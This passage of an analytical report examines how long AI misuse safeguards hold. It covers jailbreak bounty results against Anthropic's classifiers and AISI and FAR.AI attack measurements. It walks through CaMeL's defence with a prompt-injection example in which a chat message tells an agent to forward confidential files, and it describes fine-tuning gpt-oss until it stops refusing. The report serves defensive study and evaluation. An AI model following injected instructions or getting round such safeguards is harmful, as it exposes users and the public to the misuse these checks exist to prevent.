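| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The last column gives the added computation relative to the oldest design. Four attacks on that design obtained answers to all eight questions, after what testers reported was an average of 27 hours' work. One attack on the single classifier did the same after 100 hours. The bounty produced no universal jailbreak of the third design, but experts outside the program found some, with considerable effort and automated tools. Testers found no universal jailbreak of the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours.

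The saving in computation is large and well supported. The gain in robustness over the third design is less certain, because it is based on a single serious attack. If the final design were as vulnerable as the third, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 serious attacks on average, with a 48% chance of one or none. Even a design as weak as the oldest would have about a 12% chance of one or none. This calculation treats attempts as independent, which they aren't quite, and the designs guarded different models.

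Anthropic's rebuilt version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% doesn't come from the new architecture.

Getting past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks of the kind that defeated the old design lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2%, one to 49% and the other to 32.3%. This difference suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

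### Expert hours and newer models

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from the first system, using a publicly known weakness. They needed more than seven hours with the second and had to develop a new attack. AISI still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

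Two systems are too few to show a trend, and the increase isn't general. AISI found that other recent models could still be broken with basic jailbreaks, and that models well defended against biology questions were often much easier to break on other subjects. More capable models weren't noticeably more robust either. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

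Later results were also mixed. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, ran the same 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models, using combinations of more than 60 published techniques. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and 249 of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For the other two, the search had cost more than $14,200 without success. FAR.AI calls its test a floor,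 and an attack designed for these two models might cost less than one built from public techniques.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, without the classifiers that guard it in use. Some tests use a fixed set of prompts that attacking models wrote to defeat earlier OpenAI models, which gives Astra an advantage over those models. Others use an attacker that adapts over several turns, and count the model as safe only if it withstands every attempt within a given budget. Astra did better than its predecessors on both kinds of test. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

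In tests by its developer, OpenAI, Astra also withstood 99.79% of attempts to inject instructions through outside material, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker making 500 independent attempts at Astra's rate would still have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5's classifiers against cybersecurity misuse but gives no success rates. It deliberately set them to block many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and made this "safety margin" wider than for earlier models, so the added protection also blocks more legitimate questions.

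### CaMeL: limiting what a fooled model can do

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others proposed in 2025, protects agents against prompt injection. Classifiers have to recognise an attack to stop it, but CaMeL is meant to work even if no part of the system recognises the attack.

CaMeL uses two language models and an ordinary program called the interpreter. The privileged model sees the user's request but not outside material, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model reads outside material but can't use tools. The interpreter carries out the plan and labels every value with its source and who may read it.

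*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a proposed extension of CaMeL, illustrates how data moves with an example. A user wants to send Bob a message about a meeting, and Bob's email address appears somewhere in a chat channel.

1. The privileged model writes a plan with three steps: read the channel, find Bob's address and send him the message.
2. The interpreter reads the channel and labels the messages as untrusted.
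3. The quarantined model picks out an address. The interpreter stores it with a label showing that it comes from untrusted text.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the recipient, the message and their labels and then allows or denies the action.

Suppose an attacker posts a message in the channel telling the agent to forward confidential files. The message may mislead the quarantined model, but that model can only return data, such as a wrong address. The plan has no step for forwarding files, and the quarantined model can't add one.

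The attacker could instead post a false address for Bob. This leaves the plan intact and corrupts only the data, so separating the two models doesn't help. A policy against sending messages to addresses from untrusted text would stop the attack, but it would also block the user's task when the address is genuine.

CaMeL thus guarantees that outside text can't add or reorder actions, and that no action violates the policies. The guarantee depends on a correct interpreter, suitable policies and correct labels. It doesn't ensure that what the quarantined model extracts is true, so a summary of a dishonest web page may still mislead the user. It also doesn't protect against a malicious user, because CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that some Python features make strong guarantees about information flow difficult.

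The agent also completes fewer tasks, because policies block some and it can't plan others in advance. If a user asks it to do whatever a colleague's latest email requires, the privileged model can't write the steps without reading the email, and taking the steps from the email would remove the protection. CaMeL also checks each action only just before running it, so a long task may fail at the last step. CaMeLoT checks certain rules against the whole plan before running it, but it has to simplify loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

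### Why these safeguards lasted longer

Hiding a model's weights helps, since an attacker can't compute gradients or switch the classifiers off. But the weights of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are hidden too, and FAR.AI broke both models for less than $300. Hiding the safeguard's internal workings may matter more. Anthropic reports that government testers found weaknesses faster when they could see the classifiers' scores, and OpenAI let AISI read its safety monitors' reasoning to speed up testing in the same way. An equally skilled outsider may therefore need longer than the times AISI measures.

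Narrow claims explain a large part of the difference. Anthropic promised to stop universal jailbreaks in one field, and a system can do that while still answering many individual questions it should refuse. More than 30 bounty reports contained a substantial answer to the easiest of the ten questions. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a tester says that requests outside the well-protected subjects can take about 10 minutes to jailbreak, and attributes this dramatic difference to companies' investment in a subset of harms. A narrow subject also lets a company set strict classifiers without refusing much ordinary traffic.

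There is good evidence that training on fresh attacks helps, but most of it comes from the developers. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers improved with more training data and more kinds of altered examples. OpenAI trains Astra against an automated attacker, much as Mądry and colleagues trained image classifiers. Astra did well on a fixed test in which half of the prompts came from an attacker left out of training. But experts broke Anthropic's third design, which shows that such training doesn't cover every attack a skilled person can find.

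Bans and monitoring should make attacks harder, though the tests hardly measure this effect. Bounty participants could make hundreds of thousands of attempts, and OpenAI switched off some enforcement while AISI tested its systems. If a provider closed every account after 100 attempts, an attacker would need nearly 2,000 accounts to make 198,000 attempts. But a skilled attacker might need far fewer attempts, and could practise on a less closely monitored model.

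Defenders may be able to control only how difficult an attack is. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt gets past them. The proof doesn't show how to find that prompt, and Vassilev advises defenders to make finding it take more resources than attackers have.

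Developers can quickly repair safeguards only on models they serve, and these repairs make it harder to judge whether a safeguard has lasted. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company retests new models against jailbreaks found earlier, which shows that those jailbreaks no longer work but not that similar ones would fail. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. Anthropic's classifiers lasted partly because Anthropic replaced them. The design that people attacked in early 2025 has known universal jailbreaks, and the one that survived its bounty is a year newer.

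Only CaMeL has a guarantee that doesn't depend on a learned model. That guarantee is a stronger reason for trust than a high score, but it is based on CaMeL's design. CaMeL hasn't gone through a paid test comparable to Anthropic's, and such a test could reveal mistakes in the interpreter or the policies.

Four of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke were also classifiers. These four had a harder task in one respect, because an injected instruction can read like an ordinary office rule, while a useful answer about making a weapon has to contain the technical details. Constitutional Classifiers can also catch those details in the reply after missing the request. An attack on the four classifiers succeeded if the agent carried out one forbidden action, whereas a universal jailbreak had to work on all eight or ten questions. Nasr and colleagues also used a program that learned from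 scores, while bounty participants mostly worked by hand. In the first bounty, participants usually got feedback on only one submission before their final try.

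## Estimating how long an unbroken safeguard will last

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's newest classifier design without finding a universal jailbreak. Anyone relying on such a design will want to know how likely it is to hold for another thousand hours, or another year. One can estimate this from what happened to similar safeguards (the reference class). The calculation is simple, but the results depend heavily on assumptions that can't be tested with existing data.

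### Twelve out of twelve

Suppose attackers have tested n defenses of some kind and broken them all. In the 18th century Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to expect of the next case after such a run, using the sunrise as his example. Assume that a serious attack breaks each defense with the same probability p, independently of the others, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand. The chance of breaking all n is pⁿ, so after the run each value of p gets a weight proportional to pⁿ. The average of p under these weights is

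∫pⁿ⁺¹dp / ∫pⁿdp = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defenses out of twelve, so the next similar defense would fall with probability 13/14, or 93%. If attackers break only k of the n, the estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, applied the same formula to a software development method that had always produced very reliable programs. After twelve successes, the chance that the thirteenth program falls short is still 7%, which is far too high for the controls of an aircraft. They warn that such a forecast could be wrong if the sample does not reflect the population it came from, or if the new product does not belong to that population. There is no accepted measure of how similar two programs are, or how similar two defenses are.

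The twelve defenses were not fully independent either. Three of the four filters are small language models fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks. Counting those three as one leaves ten broken defenses out of ten and gives an estimate of 11/12, or 92%, so the overlap hardly changes the estimate.

Selection matters much more, because Nasr and colleagues didn't choose their defenses at random and attackers seldom publish a failure. If four failed attacks on similar defenses had gone unpublished, attackers would have broken 12 of 16 defenses, and the estimate would be 13/18, or 72%. With twelve unpublished failures, it would be 50%. Nobody knows how many failures went unpublished, so 93% is best read as the chance that attackers break the next defense they choose to write about.

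### What a failed attack is worth

Laplace's rule treats the next defense as untested. If attackers have already tried to break it and failed, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that it is truly robust:

P(robust | m failed attempts) = r / (r + (1 − r)(1 − b)ᵐ)

Let r be the share of safeguards that no attack can break, and b the probability that one serious attempt breaks a given safeguard among the rest. No data exist for either number, so this example assumes r = 5% and b = 0.7. Out of 1,000 safeguards, 50 are robust and 950 are breakable. After one attempt on each, all 50 robust safeguards and 285 of the breakable ones remain unbroken, so a surviving safeguard has a 15% chance (50 of 335) of being robust. After three independent attempts on each, about 26 breakable ones remain, and that chance rises to 66%.

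Nasr and colleagues' search program succeeded in 69% of the scenarios that people also attacked. That is close to 0.7, but it is a success rate across individual scenarios, so it doesn't measure how often a serious attempt breaks a whole defense.

The attempt also has to be serious. If it would break only 20% of breakable safeguards, its failure raises the probability from 5% to about 6%. Many of the broken defenses had been evaluated with static tests that were similarly weak.

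Several failed attempts are weaker evidence than the formula suggests if they tend to fail together. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a similar problem in software. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write the same program, hoping that the versions won't all fail on the same input. In experiments this made systems more reliable, but by much less than independent failures would have, because teams make similar mistakes and some inputs are hard for every version.

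Some safeguards are likewise hard for every attacker. Suppose half of the breakable ones are easy, with attempts succeeding 95% of the time, and half are hard, with attempts succeeding 45% of the time. The average is still 70%, but the safeguards that survive a first attempt are mostly hard ones, so the next attacker is more likely to fail too.

| Failed attempts | All breakable safeguards equally hard | Half easy, half hard | Every attacker repeats the same attack |
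|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 37% | 26% | 15% |
| 3 | 66% | 39% | 15% |
| 5 | 96% | 68% | 15% |

In the last column, the second attacker repeats the first attack exactly and learns nothing. Real attackers fall between the columns because many start from the same published methods, so a new team with a different approach adds more evidence than another run of a familiar program.

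### Another 3,000 hours

Counting attempts ignores how long each one lasted. Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula based on time. Assume that breaks come at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour of attack, so the chance of getting through t hours is e^(−λt). If every rate is equally plausible beforehand, then after t₀ hours without a break each rate has a weight proportional to e^(−λt₀). Averaging over these weights gives

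P(no break in t more hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After surviving 3,000 expert hours of attack, the safeguard has a 50% chance of lasting another 3,000 hours and a 10% chance of lasting another 27,000. It has a 5% chance of being broken within the next 158 hours. A safeguard would have to survive 57,000 hours before we could be 95% sure it would last another 3,000.

Littlewood and Strigini call the starting assumption "rather unrealistic". It gives rates between 1,000 and 1,001 breaks per hour the same weight as rates between 0 and 1. Expressing ignorance about the break rate λ with weights proportional to 1/√λ instead raises the chance of another 3,000 hours without a break from 50% to 71%, while weights proportional to λ lower it to 25%.

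It takes a lot of testing to settle such differences. In one of their examples, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and its buyer wants an even chance that it will run for another million. They show that the buyer can conclude this only if he already thought the chance was nearly even before the test. Most of the confidence in a long life therefore has to come from something other than a short test, such as knowledge of how the system works.

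### Gott's rule and the Lindy effect

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula without mentioning failure rates. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and assumed that he was seeing it at no special moment in its history. On that assumption, there was a 50% chance that his visit fell in the middle half of the Wall's life, in which case it would stand for between a third of its current age and three times its current age longer. Gott told a friend that there was an even chance of the Wall lasting more than two and two-thirds years but less than 24, and it came down 20 years later.

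Gott (1993) turned this into a general rule. If an observer is equally likely to arrive at any point in a thing's life, the chance that its future is at least Y times as long as its past is 1/(1 + Y). Setting Y = t/t₀ gives t₀/(t₀ + t). For a safeguard that has survived 3,000 hours, Gott's 95% range for its remaining life is 77 to 117,000 hours, which is too wide to help with most decisions.

The Lindy effect is a related claim about things that don't wear out, such as ideas and technologies: the longer they have lasted, the longer they can be expected to last. In *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which is about signals from other civilisations, the expected remaining life is a constant a times the present age, and lifetimes then follow a power law. The chance of lasting t more hours becomes

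(t₀ / (t₀ + t))^(1 + 1/a)

If a is 1, a safeguard that has survived 3,000 hours will last another 3,000 on average, but it has only a 25% chance of lasting that much longer, because a few very long-lived safeguards raise the average. Gott's rule is the limit as a grows without bound.

When a safeguard survives attacks, observers learn that it is probably not one of the weak ones. Neither rule implies that surviving makes it stronger, and its weaknesses may be the same after 3,000 hours as on the first day.

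The physicist Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, objects that Gott's argument doesn't support predictions about a thing whose age is known. Before the age is known, one can say that half of all things in progress are in the first half of their lives. Once it is known, the prediction has to come from prior knowledge of lifetimes in general, excluding those shorter than the present age. Let Π(T) be the share of similar things that last at least T. Then the chance that a thing of age t₀ lasts a further time t is Π(t₀ + t)/Π(t₀), which agrees with Gott's rule only if Π falls in proportion to 1/T.

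An example from baseball shows the difference. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had gone 79 years without winning the World Series. Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Caves assumes they had the same chance each year as the other teams and calculates 26%. They won in 2005, which proves little by itself, but Caves's estimate uses relevant information that Gott's rule leaves out.

Gott applied his 95% range to the 313 world leaders in power on one day in 1993 and reports, in *Space Longevity*, a success rate of 94.55% with one case undecided. Caves would expect this result for a large group observed at a random moment. The rule can still be badly wrong about individuals. For a president one week into a four-year term, it gives an even chance of leaving office within another week.

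Caves concludes that the rule suits only things with no identifiable time scale, but safeguards often have one. Attackers needed an average of 27 hours for each universal jailbreak of Anthropic's older two-classifier design, and AISI's experts have needed between 10 minutes and about seven hours for others. Companies also replace models every few months. An estimate for a new classifier should start from those figures, although a safeguard that has already survived 3,000 hours is not typical of them.

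### Unbreakable or merely hard to break

The updating example and the duration formula can give very different answers. Suppose that 5% of safeguards are unbreakable and that the fraction of the others surviving t hours of attack is 30/(30 + t), so half of them break within 30 hours and about 1% survive 3,000 hours. A safeguard that has survived 3,000 hours then has an 84% chance of being unbreakable and an 86% chance of surviving another 27,000 hours. If no safeguard is unbreakable, the chance of surviving another 27,000 hours is 10%.

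The whole difference comes from the assumed 5%. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) distinguish evidence that a system has no faults from evidence that it fails less often than some limit. They argue that good engineering practice supports the first kind of claim, but that safety standards routinely treat it as support for the second.

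The probability that a learned classifier has no faults should be close to zero, because AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and large neural networks seem to make some mistakes on every task. So the duration formula is more suitable, and the 66% from three failed attacks is too optimistic. A design like CaMeL is different because its interpreter and policies are ordinary programs, which can in principle be free of a certain kind of fault.

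### Unfinished lifetimes and the attacker's clock

Replacing these assumptions with data requires knowing how long past safeguards lasted. Some are still unbroken, so their full lifetimes are unknown. Statisticians call such cases censored, and leaving them out biases the estimate.

Suppose testers broke three safeguards after 10, 20 and 30 hours, and stopped testing two others after 100 and 140 hours without breaking them. The three known lifetimes average 20 hours. Counting the other two as broken when testing stopped raises the average to 60 hours. If breaks come at a constant rate, the best estimate of the average lifetime is the total time under attack divided by the number of breaks, which is 300 hours divided by three, or 100 hours.

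This works only if testing stops for reasons unrelated to how close the safeguard was to breaking. If testers give up because they have run out of ideas, the safeguards they leave unbroken tend to be the strongest, and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high when companies replace safeguards because they have begun to leak. A safeguard's recorded lifetime is also too long if someone broke it earlier and didn't report it.

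Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, use these methods on language models, though not on safeguards. They asked nine models questions, kept the conversations that began with a correct answer, and then pressed the model with up to eight misleading, emotional or impolite follow-ups. A conversation fails at the first turn in which the model abandons its answer, and counts as censored if the model holds out for all eight. The basic quantity is the hazard h(t), the probability of failing at turn t after getting through all the earlier turns. The chance of getting past turn t is

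S(t) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(t))

With a hazard of 10% at every turn, for instance, 43% of conversations would survive all eight turns. In the real data, an abrupt change between one prompt and the next sharply raised the hazard. A large total change over the conversation was associated with a lower hazard, perhaps because models that had coped with several shifts were adapting to them. The duration formula assumes a constant failure rate, and may therefore describe long attacks on safeguards poorly too. The same analysis would suit jailbreak tests if testers recorded when each attempt began, when it ended and whether it succeeded.

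They would also have to decide how to measure time. Calendar time is misleading because it includes months in which nobody attacks. If one safeguard has faced 40 hours of serious attack in two years of use, and another has faced 3,000 hours in a month, the second has withstood 75 times as much attack even though the first has been in use 24 times as long.

Computer security researchers faced this question in the early 1990s. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* tentatively proposes treating a security breach like an ordinary system failure, so that the same tools could estimate its probability. A companion paper, *Towards operational measures of computer security: Experimentation and modelling*, describes two experiments on how to measure the effort an attack takes and the reward it brings. The reward determines how much effort a safeguard will attract, so a classifier that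 protects something worth stealing may face as much attack effort in a week as its predecessor faced in a year.

The duration formula, however, counts 100 people working for 30 hours each and 10 people working for 300 hours each as the same evidence, even though the second group has a better chance of finding a difficult attack. About 183 people shared the 4,720 hours of Anthropic's first bounty, or roughly 26 hours each. All of them could easily have missed an attack that takes one person 100 hours of continuous work, as one attack on a later design did.

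Deliberate attacks also differ from random failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time. Ordinary users will almost never encounter such a fault, but an attacker looks for it and, once they find it, can trigger it every day.

### Which past cases count

All of these estimates change with the choice of reference class. Applying Laplace's rule to several reasonable choices gives the following probabilities of a break:

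| Reference class | Broken | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Published language-model defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked | 12 of 12 | 93% |
| Image defenses of 2018 without a proof | 7 of 9 | 73% |
| Anthropic's four later classifier designs, by a universal jailbreak | 3 of 4 | 67% |
| Four leading models that FAR.AI attacked with published techniques | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| CaMeL, in a large paid test | 0 of 0 | 50% |

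The last row has no data, so its 50% comes entirely from the rule's assumption that every probability was equally plausible at the start.

An event can be classified in many ways, and its probability can change with the classification. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that the main definitions of probability all face versions of this problem, including the frequency definition, with which philosophers had mostly associated it. Another of these definitions treats a probability as a person's degree of belief, but someone who calls the 5% in the earlier example a personal judgement still has to explain which experience it rests on.

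*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that the problem is more manageable across many predictions, where statistical tools can reduce it efficiently, though they can't solve it for a single case. An insurer covering hundreds of AI products could check whether about 70% of the safeguards it gave a 70% chance of being broken were in fact broken, but a hospital that depends on one chatbot couldn't check its estimate this way.

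The break rate among defenses that outsiders have seriously attacked is more useful than the rate among all published defenses. Suppose researchers have published 200 defenses of some kind, and outsiders have seriously attacked 40 and broken 36. Then 18% of the published defenses have a known break, compared with 90% of the tested ones. The 18% figure is low mostly because outsiders have attacked so few of the defenses, so it is a poor guide to what will happen when someone attacks the next one. The 90% figure is better, but it is still biased by how attackers choose their targets.

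Littlewood and Strigini give two reasons for caution about a safeguard that is guaranteed by design. The proof can contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the system people run. Nearly two decades later, they complained that nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Without such records, one can have good reasons to trust a guarantee but be unable to put a number on that trust.

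Estimation is also difficult for deployed systems that their owners keep repairing. Repairs help, but with diminishing returns, because testing finds the most conspicuous faults first. In one command-and-control program that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364.

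A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini say that one can be confident it hasn't only after running the program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. Hours of attack on an earlier version of a safeguard therefore count only in part towards the new version, and hardly at all after a thorough redesign. If a company changes its classifier after testers have attacked it for 3,000 hours without breaking it, and they then spend 100 hours on the new version, the duration formula gives between a 3% and 51% chance that the new version will stay unbroken for the next 3,000 hours, depending on how many of the old hours still count.

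It is usually best to start with a narrow class of closely related safeguards, even if it has only a handful of members. The record of Anthropic's previous four classifiers is a better guide to how long its next one will last than the record of twelve defenses with little in common. Looking at a wider class afterward helps guard against reading too much into four cases.

### When the attacker is a program

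Estimates based on human hours assume that future attackers will resemble past ones. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues still considered human experts the better attackers, at least for the time being, and described automated attacks on language models as slow, expensive and hard to tune.

Automated attacks had already become much more efficient. GCG, a 2023 attack that searches for a string of characters, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a 20-token string. The newer search program, in which a language model rewrites the most promising attempts, typically needed between 13 and 110 queries when it succeeded. The two programs attacked different systems for different purposes, so the ratio doesn't measure progress, but it shows how much a capable model can reduce the number of queries by proposing sensible changes instead of random ones. AISI's automated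 attack of February 2026 and the tools that helped experts break Anthropic's third classifier design also suggest that automated methods have become more efficient.

Such tools shorten every estimate that converts attacker effort into calendar time. Suppose experts spend 100 hours a month attacking a safeguard that has already survived 3,000. At that pace, the next 3,000 hours take two and a half years and the next 27,000 take more than 22. If automation doubles the effective effort every six months, the 3,000 hours take 13 months and the 27,000 take two and a half years. The chance that the safeguard survives another two and a half years then falls from 50% to 10%. The doubling time is an assumption, but any steady growth shortens long forecasts the most.

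Counting automated work in expert hours may even overstate how long the safeguard will last. A program can try thousands of variations that no person would have the patience to try, and it may find a kind of weakness that human testers never look for. The testers' 3,000 hours would then be weak evidence of how the safeguard will do against that program, and a cautious estimate would restart the count of hours survived near zero.

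Defenders can use the same programs before they release a safeguard, and thousands of hours of automated attack may soon be affordable for any large company. Littlewood and Strigini saw a similar change in ordinary software when faster, cheaper computers made it possible to simulate very long tests. Other doubts then became more important, especially whether the test environment and the program judging the results could be trusted. Nasr and colleagues warn that the models that judge jailbreak tests are unreliable and open to attack. If such a judge misses a certain kind of harmful answer, running the automated tests for longer will not catch it.

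## Relying on a safeguard that has not been broken

Someone has to decide whether to release a model whose safety depends on an unbroken safeguard, even when the odds that it will hold are uncertain. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capability, meaning one that could amplify existing ways of causing such harm. Calling a safeguard "robust" doesn't settle whether it meets that standard, because people use the word for very different claims.

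### Four meanings of "robust"

- Nobody knows of an attack. Checking this takes only a search of published work, and the result means little unless serious attackers have tried. When Li and colleagues published RMU in 2024, no known prompt extracted the hazardous knowledge, but Łucki and colleagues found prompts that recovered much of it the same year.
- A stated effort has found no attack. The evidence is a record of who attacked, for how long, with what access, and what would have counted as success. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) makes this claim about Claude Fable 5. Government, private and internal testers had attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak.
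- Any attack costs more than a stated sum. This is hard to show, because every attack that someone has priced gives an upper limit on the cost, and the claim needs a lower limit. Developers can search for cheaper attacks or offer a large reward for one. Filtering the training data is meant to support such a claim, since an attacker has to obtain the missing text, although the computation has turned out to be cheap.
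- No attack is possible under stated assumptions. This takes a proof, plus evidence that the system people actually run satisfies the assumptions. CaMeL's guarantee that outside text can't add steps to an agent's plan is of this kind.

A safeguard with no known universal jailbreak can still fail against a narrower attack. Three days after Fable 5's launch in June 2026, the US government restricted access to it because Amazon researchers had found a way around some of its cybersecurity safeguards. The bypass was narrow, so Anthropic could still truthfully say that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

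### Repairing a served model, publishing an open one

The government's order covered all foreign nationals. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nearly three weeks later. Anthropic had left the model unchanged and added a classifier that recognises the reported technique and sends requests that use it to an older model.

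Anthropic says that the classifier blocks this one technique in more than 99% of cases. The repair also made the model less useful, because the classifier flags harmless coding requests more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* (2026). A repair can't undo answers that the model has already given, or stop a jailbreak that its finder keeps secret.

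With an open-weight model, even this much is impossible. The developer can publish a better version, but people can keep using the old one.

Suppose attackers have a 20% chance of breaking a safeguard in any given year. If a provider notices every break immediately and repairs it within a month, its served model would be exposed for about two months over ten years. For published weights, the chance of a break within ten years is 89%, and the model would be exposed for about six of those years on average. An open-weight safeguard therefore has to last as long as the danger. The danger may shrink if society becomes better protected or if other public models can give the same help, but the developer controls neither.

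### Testing the model as if the safeguard had failed

A developer can avoid relying on a safeguard by measuring, before release, how dangerous the model is with the safeguard removed. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, an open-weight model from 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They fine-tuned the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% while largely preserving its other abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

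On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher on one test, and lower on the rest, than o3, a model that OpenAI offers as a service and had judged to be below High capability. On outside tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a rival open-weight model, with web browsing. Further training hardly improved its hacking, and no version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

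This argument for release holds even if attackers remove the refusals on the first day, provided the tests came close to the worst case. Wallace and colleagues list reasons why the tests may have fallen short. Their training data were limited, their software tools were simple, and they didn't restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Attackers will also have better methods in later years and can apply them to the same weights.

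Comparing a model with those already public has another weakness. If each new open-weight model scores three points above the last, no single release looks like a large step, but ten releases add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to weigh the absolute risk too. They also say that even small open-weight models could reach High capability if progress continues at a similar pace. The developer would then know from the test that the model is dangerous without its safeguard, and would have to trust the safeguard or keep the weights private.

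### Safety cases

A safety case sets out the whole argument for a release so that others can check it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace them to safety-critical industries. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes cases based on a model's inability to cause the harm in question from those based on measures to control what it can do. The gpt-oss study offers evidence of inability. A model that can cause the harm needs the second kind of case, which has to address the possibility that its safeguards will fail.

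Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through one for a hypothetical served model. Paid testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long they take. It then estimates how much this delay would reduce misuse, using the relation

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of answers an attacker has obtained, Q is the number they could get per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the time they spend evading the safeguards. p_pre is the chance of success after a given time without safeguards, and p_post is the chance with them. The equation means that the safeguards delay attackers but don't otherwise change how useful the answers are.

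For example, suppose an attacker needs 150 answers and could get five a day from an unguarded model, which would take 30 days. Evading the safeguards adds 60 days, for a total of 90. Suppose also that anyone who gets all the answers has a 10% chance of causing the harm, and nobody succeeds with fewer. If half of all attackers would persist for 30 days but only 5% would persist for 90, the safeguards cut the success rate per attempt from 5% to 0.5%. With 20 attempts a year, the expected number of successes falls from one a year to one in ten years. The developer multiplies this number by the expected damage, subtracts the risk that would exist without the model, and compares the result with a threshold fixed in advance.

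Clymer and colleagues then simulate what happens when a universal jailbreak suddenly appears and makes the safeguards useless. Because attackers in this scenario need months of work, the risk rises gradually and takes three months to pass the threshold. A developer that reacts within one month can therefore keep the risk acceptable, if necessary by restricting access to the model. To notice a break in time, the developer keeps testers working throughout the deployment and has them search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks. The case therefore depends on detection and response as well as on the safeguard.

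The three months come from what Clymer and colleagues call a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Their simulation assumes that a newly released jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, though a well-publicised one might attract more people. The case covers only novices with less than $30,000, and leaves open how to handle harms that take a few days. It also can't apply to published weights, because it requires the safeguards to stay in place and the developer to be able to correct the deployment.

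In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applied the idea to training, where the threat is a model that acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI wants developers to document their safety measures in a structured way before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

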